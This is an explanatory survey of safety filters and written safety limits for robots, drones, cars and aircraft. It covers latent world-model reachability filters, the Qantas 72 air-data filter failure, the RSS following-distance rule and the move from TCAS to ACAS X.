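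Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. Under pushes on flat ground, the new critic missed 8 per cent of falls and SafeFall missed 17 per cent. On uneven ground, they missed 18 and 25 per cent respectively. The new critic's average warning time on flat ground was about 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.24 seconds for SafeFall. But it raised more false alarms. These error rates don't fit the overall accuracy of about 60 per cent listed for both predictors in the same table, so the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

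The critic had trained only on flat ground and missed more falls on uneven ground, which suggests that learned constraints in general can become less reliable outside their training conditions. The experiment provides little evidence about sensor error, because Ju and colleagues list observation noise among their test conditions but report results only for changes to the actions, the pushes and the ground.

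Derajić learns only part of the constraint, using networks to correct a measured distance. In simulations and in trials on ground robots and drones, this method avoided collisions better than hand-designed constraints, especially when obstacles moved. It still does not protect against obstacles that the sensors miss.

### Filters on a learned world model

Some limits are hard to express as a formula. A household robot should not spill the contents of a bag, but engineers can't easily write down how sweets slide around in a soft bag as a gripper lifts it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replace the formula with a world model, a network that learns from recorded images and actions to predict what will happen next.

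The world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change that list. A person labels images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table, and a classifier learns to recognise failures from the latent state. The software then uses the model's predictions to run a version of the backward reachability calculation, which produces a value function and a fallback policy that avoids failure for as long as possible.

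The resulting latent safety filter works more like a switch than a projection. When the predicted value after the proposed action is too low, the fallback policy takes over, even if a smaller correction would have been enough.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with a known safe set. One version received camera images and the car's heading, and another received the exact state. From 250 positions where a crash was avoidable, the image-based version avoided it in 240 cases and the exact-state version in 246. With clear images and 2,000 recorded runs for training, using the camera instead of the exact state reduced safety only slightly.

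In the next, harder task, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent of 50 runs. In one example, it detected 14 steps in advance that the blocks were bound to fall. A hand-written rule about contact would have been useless, because the arm was allowed to touch and tilt the blocks.

Researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm, using a policy that had learned to lift an open bag of sweets by the wrong end. Spills became 63.6 per cent less frequent, which is consistent with a fall from 11 runs with spills to 4, out of 15 for each version. The filter also made most of the remaining spills small. This protection is useful for a task without a workable formula, but it is far weaker than the guarantee that a valid barrier function gives when its assumptions hold.

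### Situations missing from the training data

A world model can be wrong about anything that its training data did not cover. In another test with the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues trained the model on data with no right turns. The filter then treated failure as unavoidable from any position where only a right turn could prevent it, which made it too cautious.

Missing data can also make a filter underestimate danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car whose model was trained without examples of the car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the model predicted a drive into that area, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place outside it. A filter that relies on this prediction will permit the drive.

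Seo and colleagues treat gaps in the model's knowledge as a hazard. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter counts an action as a failure if their predictions differ too much. It ignores differences caused by ordinary randomness, because more data would not remove them. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from both known failures and unfamiliar situations. They applied this method to a robot arm, including in a game of Jenga where the training data covered few of the ways the tower can fall.

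Conformal prediction, the ranking method discussed earlier for random noise, sets the threshold for disagreement between the networks. The calibration data contain only familiar situations, because nobody has labelled examples of the unknown. The method can therefore limit how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for a new one, but not how often the networks agree on a wrong prediction about something new.

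### Hazards that the sensor cannot see

Better training does not help if the sensor never records what makes a situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies this with two cooking tasks on a real robot arm.

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 degrees Celsius. A filter with an ordinary camera and a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed in 85 per cent of its trials, because it is hard to judge the wax's temperature from its appearance.

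A simple classifier correctly labelled wax as safe or overheated in 87 per cent of the ordinary images, but this figure overstates its performance because most of the images showed safe wax. When safe and unsafe images counted equally, accuracy fell to 63 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. With thermal images, accuracy on the same measure was 98 per cent.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera could detect a spill, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. Across 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that used only the camera predicted a less than 20 per cent chance of a spill for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor did so once.

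Kim and colleagues tried a different fix for each task. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, so the robot needed the thermal camera only during training. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It had learned that lifting prevents overheating, but it still couldn't measure the temperature, so it intervened earlier and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with a thermal camera.

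For the rice, they used conformal prediction to set a stricter threshold for the predicted risk, aiming to miss about 12 per cent of spills. Both models then spilled rice in 14 per cent of the trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the model with the touch sensor allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only model in 18 per cent. Calibration made the two models about equally safe, but the camera-only model had less information and reached that level of safety by refusing most harmless movements.

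The drones' false positions cause the same problem. If two traffic situations produce identical readings, no constraint that uses only those readings can distinguish them, whether it is hand-written or learned. The drone needs another source of information, such as a camera, or it has to treat both situations as dangerous.

### Hazards that the model discards

A filter can also miss an obstacle that is plainly visible. A world model compresses images to predict what comes next, and may drop details that add little to the prediction. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested three ways to preserve the details that matter for safety.

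The simulation placed a ball in a U-shaped maze with a block in a random position. The filter received the ball's position and speed and two camera images that showed the block. In the first filter design, a classifier learned to recognise dangerous actions from an existing world model's latent state. In the second, the world model also learned from the safety labels. The third left the world model unchanged and gave the filter a separate network that learned from the images only what it needed to predict danger.

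To test whether the block's position affected each design's answer, the researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position. The same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The first design gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The second distinguished the scenes in 10 per cent of the pairs, and the separate network did so in 86 per cent.

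All three filters used a threshold that should accept only 2 per cent of dangerous actions, and all came close to that rate. The table shows how much they differed in other respects. The figures for goals reached cover only runs in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal.

| Design | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions accepted when the block was the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
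| Existing world model | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety network | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first filter met its guaranteed failure rate of about 2 per cent overall, but it accepted 15 per cent of the actions that would have led to a collision because of the block. Most of the dangers in the data came from the walls, which the filter could detect from the ball's position. A filter can therefore meet a guarantee averaged over all dangers and still fail often on one kind.

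Mootz and colleagues also prove that poor information makes a filter conservative. Suppose a filter groups similar latent states and actions and makes one decision for each group. If a group contains 99 safe actions and one dangerous action, the filter can reject the dangerous one only by rejecting all 100. At the resolution the researchers chose, about 96 per cent of safe actions in the first design shared a group with a dangerous one, compared with about 45 per cent for the separate network. The filters in the table can make finer distinctions within a group, so they refused far fewer actions than these percentages suggest.

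Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of its goals, but it hit a wall in 37 per cent of all runs and the block in 11 per cent. The separate network reduced these collision rates to 6 and 1 per cent. The other two filters had wall collisions in 1 per cent of runs or less, partly because they often stopped the ball before it got anywhere. The experiment covers one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, so its 2 per cent limit does not strictly apply to a planner trying to reach a goal. A separate network can recover a block that the world model discarded, but none of the designs can recover anything that was never in the images.

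## Aircraft and cars with written safety limits

On some airliners, flight computers push the nose down when the aircraft nears a stall, even if the pilot is pulling it up. Designers of driverless cars have written similar rules for braking when the gap ahead gets too short. Engineers wrote these limits by hand, and the systems that apply them depend on sensors working in rain, ice and traffic.

Most of these systems don't calculate the nearest permitted action, so we can learn more from their history about constraints and sensing than about projection. The airliner's computers add a correction, the car can switch to a preset braking response, and the collision-avoidance system on large aircraft only gives the pilots a rate at which to climb or descend.

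### The Qantas 72 accident

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 303 passengers and 12 crew. Shortly after 12:40 local time, one of its three air data units, which supply the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed, began to send false values. Two minutes later, the aircraft abruptly pitched nose down and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

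Three years later, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), which found that at least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously. Among people whose position investigators could establish, 7 per cent of those wearing a seat belt needed hospital treatment, compared with 32 per cent of those seated without one and 52 per cent of those out of their seats.

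The constraint behind the pitch-down limits the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If it gets too high, the wings stall and lose much of their lift, so the flight computers lower the nose when the angle passes a threshold. On this flight the true angle was about 2 degrees, but the computers briefly used a value of 26 degrees.

### How two spikes got through the filter

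The designers had expected sensors to fail. The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, one for each air data unit. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three values, so a single wrong value had little effect. The angle of attack needed a different rule because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both sensors on the right can be wrong in the same way, which makes the middle value wrong too.

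The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared all three only to detect faults. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored both and kept using the last good result for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected its air data unit for the rest of the flight.

This worked for single spikes, sudden lasting changes and slow drifts. It failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart:

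1. The first spike made the computers hold the last good value, 2.3 degrees.
2. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average without comparing the sensors. A second spike of 50.6 degrees was present at that moment, and the average of 50.6 and 2.3 is about 26.
4. When the second spike ended, a limit on how fast the value could change made it fall back gradually. The designers had added this limit to suppress sudden errors, but here it prolonged one.

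The stall protection then moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees, and a second mechanism, which counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, but the stick had no effect for about two seconds.

A larger error could have done less harm, because the computers would have switched to a mode without the stall protection if the calculated angle had exceeded 30 degrees. Only the 6-degree correction would then have remained.

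The flaw dated from 1991 and 1992, when the manufacturer redesigned this part of the software to fix a problem found in flight tests. In its safety assessment, the manufacturer considered that a false high angle might push the nose down, but did not identify this sequence of spikes. The maker of the air data unit had not foreseen repeated spikes either. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably attached the labels of some measurements to the values of others, but could not establish what triggered this.

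Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a unit that failed in this way. Another Qantas A330 had the same kind of failure in December 2008, and its crew switched off the air data function after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a pitch-down. Airbus then redesigned the filter. It also reviewed how the computers processed other measurements and found further weaknesses. The manufacturer improved the unit's built-in fault detection. For future designs, the ATSB recommends examining how each operating mode responds to different inputs, particularly when the software changes modes.

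### A correct limit and a false state

The stall limit itself was sound, since pushing the nose down would have been the right response to a true angle of 26 degrees. The accident happened because the protection applied the limit to a false angle and had enough authority over the controls to act on it.

Such a layer therefore adds a hazard as well as removing one. If the computers could only warn the crew, the same spikes would have produced a false stall warning instead of throwing people against the ceiling. A designer can reduce this hazard by limiting what the layer may do when an error would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the A330's stall protection acts only if the measured angle of attack stays too high for two seconds. One faulty unit can't trigger it, because the computers reject that unit after one second.

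Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. According to the Indonesian transport safety committee's 2019 final report, one angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high. An automatic system called MCAS relied on that sensor alone, and the false reading caused it to push the nose down repeatedly.

That error was a lasting bias, which the A330's filter handled well. The A330's computers had two other sensors for comparison and would have rejected a unit with a constant error of 21 degrees within about a second. The 737 had only two sensors, so comparing them could have shown that they disagreed, but not which one was wrong.

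Comparing three sensors also goes wrong when two fail in the same way, because the computers then reject the correct one. The A330's designers knew this but considered two simultaneous failures extremely improbable.

### The following-distance rule for cars

Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, proposed a set of driving rules for automated cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns everyday principles, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. The rules are meant to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident, but no car can prevent others from driving into it.

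The simplest rule covers two cars in one lane. Write *v*₁ for the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ for that of the front car. The front car may brake at up to *B* at any moment. The rear car takes a time *t* to respond, during which it may still be accelerating at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b* or harder. The smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*₁*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*₁ + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₂² / (2*B*)

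or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.4 metres before braking and 124 metres while braking, and the front car needs 56 metres to stop. The safe gap is therefore about 83 metres, compared with 60 metres under the two-second rule.

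When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. If several cars surround it, each sets a limit on its acceleration, and it obeys the strictest. A safety layer could enforce this limit by projection, which would mean braking at exactly 4 m/s². *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) instead uses RSS in a Simplex switch, which hands control back to the main controller once the gap is comfortably safe.

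The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is short. The cars can collide only after the gap becomes unsafe, and starting the prescribed response at that moment is still enough to prevent a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, software that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the rule for travel along a lane. The proof holds as long as the numbers in the formula are accurate for the two cars and the road.

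### When the numbers are wrong

A false assumption can have serious consequences even if the rear car keeps a gap of 83 metres. The table is based on the worst case, in which the front car brakes without warning while the rear car is still accelerating.

| What is really true | Gap needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 83 m | No collision |
| Front car is doing 28 m/s | 90 m | 8 m/s |
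| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 94 m | 9 m/s |
| Rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² | 125 m | 16 m/s |
| Front car stops instantly | 139 m | 21 m/s |

In the second row, the sensor reads the front car's speed as 30 metres per second when it is actually 28. This 7 per cent error adds about 7 metres to the gap. Losing a quarter of the rear car's braking adds 41 metres, so in this example the state of the road matters far more than the accuracy of the speed sensor. The state of the road is also harder to measure, because how well the tyres grip isn't known until the car brakes.

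The 125-metre figure assumes that the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are on a dry patch. If the whole road is slippery and neither car can brake at more than 3 m/s², the gap needed falls to about 31 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing the difference in grip between two cars in slightly different places.

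*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines these assumptions and lists many reasons why a car may brake worse than expected, including hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, and a bend that uses up some of the grip. The car in front may also brake better than expected because its owner fitted different tyres, or stop abruptly because a boulder has fallen onto the road.

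They also found that the formula misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the braking strengths in the example are reversed, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero because the rear car would stop well short of where the front car stops. But the rear car is faster for the first moments after it reacts, and would hit the front car unless it started at least 2.4 metres behind. The original proof assumed that the front car brakes harder, so it did not cover this case. Koopman and colleagues added a term to the formula to cover it.

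The larger problem is that no single set of numbers suits all conditions. For two cars at 25 metres per second, the calculated gap ranges from 1.4 to 727 metres. The smallest is for a rear car with excellent grip behind a car on a slippery surface, and the largest is for a rear car on ice behind one that can stop almost at once. With good grip for both, the gap is about 40 metres, so always keeping 727 metres would be safe but impractical.

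Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that regulators should choose the values, because each value determines what one driver may assume about another, and that the values can differ for wet roads, ice or snow. Assuming a very high limit for the front car's braking makes the rule safer, but in the extreme case drivers must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which would stop traffic from flowing normally.

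Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as flat dry roads or icy hills. Engineers can prove a safe gap for each category, and the car chooses the category from its sensors, maps and weather reports. Near a bridge in almost freezing weather, for example, it would switch to a cautious category before it detected any ice. This moves the uncertainty from the formula to the choice of category, and the proof no longer applies if the car picks the wrong one.

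Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded this work and employed one of its authors, so the work is closer to a revision by the rule's supporters than to an independent test. It still concedes that safety cannot be guaranteed in some situations.

Sensing errors are a separate difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems to detect each object, and argue that this greatly reduces the testing needed to show a very low error rate. If each system makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But this estimate is valid only if the errors are independent, and heavy rain, for example, could affect both systems at once.

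*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* lists regulations and standards among the uses of RSS. IEEE 2846, a relevant standard published in 2022, sets out the assumptions about other road users that developers of such safety models must consider, including how hard another car may brake. It does not require the RSS formula.

### From rules to an optimised table

Aircraft have a longer record with written rules than automated cars. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) locates nearby aircraft by exchanging radio signals with them. If a collision seems likely, it tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. The US Congress required TCAS after a collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people in 1986, and large aircraft worldwide now carry it.

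*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS chooses a maneuver. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates how soon the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If both values are small, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes five seconds to respond, and picks the direction that leaves more room. It then chooses the lowest vertical speed that gives enough separation. This is the closest these systems come to making the smallest correction, though TCAS selects the speed from a short list.

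Over the years, engineers added many special rules to aircraft collision avoidance logic to compensate for sensor errors and differences in how pilots responded. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) reports that nobody could say any longer why some of these rules were there. Those rules are risky to change because engineers can't tell which situations they were meant to handle.

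A 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed the weakness of assuming that pilots will respond in one particular way. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended and collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that the collision would not have happened if TCAS had detected that the first crew was not complying and instructed the second to climb. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

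The successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a table of numbers. Designers first model how sensors err, how aircraft move and how pilots respond. They also assign penalties, with a very high one for a near collision and small ones for issuing an alert, reversing it or demanding a steeper climb. Software then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each situation one step earlier, it calculates the average future penalty for every advisory and records the advisory with the lowest. It repeats this until the table is full.

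The full problem has as many as 10 million situations, but the calculation takes about 10 minutes on an ordinary computer. In flight, the system updates a probability distribution over the possible states once per second and uses the table to find the best advisory for that distribution. The model can include the possibility that a pilot ignores an instruction, so the designers don't need a separate rule for each kind of disobedience.

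Whether the system issues an alert depends on the penalties its designers assign to collisions and alerts. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an alert has a penalty of 1. In one encounter, the risk of collision is 0.02 per cent without an alert and 0.005 per cent with one. The expected penalty is 2 without an alert and 1.5 with one, so the system issues an alert. If the designers raised the penalty for an alert to 2, the expected penalty with an alert would be 2.5, and the system would not issue one in the same encounter.

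People still choose the costs, the models, the available advisories and how finely the table divides up the possible situations, but they no longer write the rule for each situation. The quality of the table also depends on the models. If a model includes random sensor noise but leaves out repeated false spikes like those on Qantas 72, the optimisation does not account for them.

The published comparisons with TCAS favour the new system. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it significantly improved both safety and everyday operation in simulations with recorded radar data. Londner (2015) simulated an unmanned aircraft that changed its vertical speed to move into the path of a manned one. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, was safer than TCAS and handled these manoeuvres better.

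Reducing alerts can also improve safety. Smith (2013), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*, notes that TCAS alerts so often during some approaches to parallel runways that pilots frequently switch off its instructions to climb or descend. A conservative constraint can therefore leave an aircraft with less protection than a more permissive one. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, early tests of ACAS X focused on avoiding unnecessary alerts and improving the risk ratio, which compares the risk of a collision with and without the system.

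Katz (2025) lists ACAS X among the collision-avoidance systems that regulators have accepted. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) describes it as still under test at the laboratory, which has run it through millions of simulated near misses. That is far more encounters than TCAS will ever have in service, but people wrote the models that generated them.

### What service records can show

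Accidents reveal consequences that simulations leave out. The simulated drone study counted encounters, while the ATSB could count injuries and relate them to seat belt use. It also found that the failed unit flooded the Qantas crew with false warnings, and that the one message identifying what to switch off did not appear in time. Testing the filter alone would have revealed neither the injuries nor the problems with the warnings.

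Qantas 72 is the only known case of this fault moving an A330 or A340 in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB notes that this is within the European limit of one in 10 million hours for failures with such consequences. But the rate is hard to establish from a single event, and at 95 per cent confidence it could be as high as about one in 6 million hours.

Investigators know of three flights on which an air data unit failed in this way, and the failure led to pitch-downs on one of them. The protection looks extremely reliable per flight hour but much less reliable per failure of this kind. The rate per failure is more useful for a machine whose sensors fail often.

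It is hard to collect enough driving hours to show that automated cars are safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at about one per million hours. By the same arithmetic as for the robot arm's perfect record, showing with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car's rate is lower takes about 3 million hours without a fatal accident, or 90 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take a thousand times the distance, and a change to the software could make the earlier record irrelevant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this to argue for proofs, but evidence about tyres and sensors still has to come from driving.

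*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) estimates that jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 100 million flight hours, a tenth of the rate in 1970. Better radar and air traffic control contributed to this drop along with TCAS, so the rate alone doesn't show how much TCAS helped. The Überlingen collision also had several causes, and either a different instruction from the controller or a better rule in TCAS would have prevented it.

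Successes are also harder to count than failures. The summary of *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* credits TCAS, by then on more than 25,000 aircraft, with preventing several catastrophic accidents. That probably outweighs the known failures by a wide margin, but when a crew follows an advisory and the aircraft pass safely, investigators can only estimate whether they would have collided otherwise. A comparison with similar aircraft flying without TCAS would help, but large airliners are required to carry it, so no such fleet exists.
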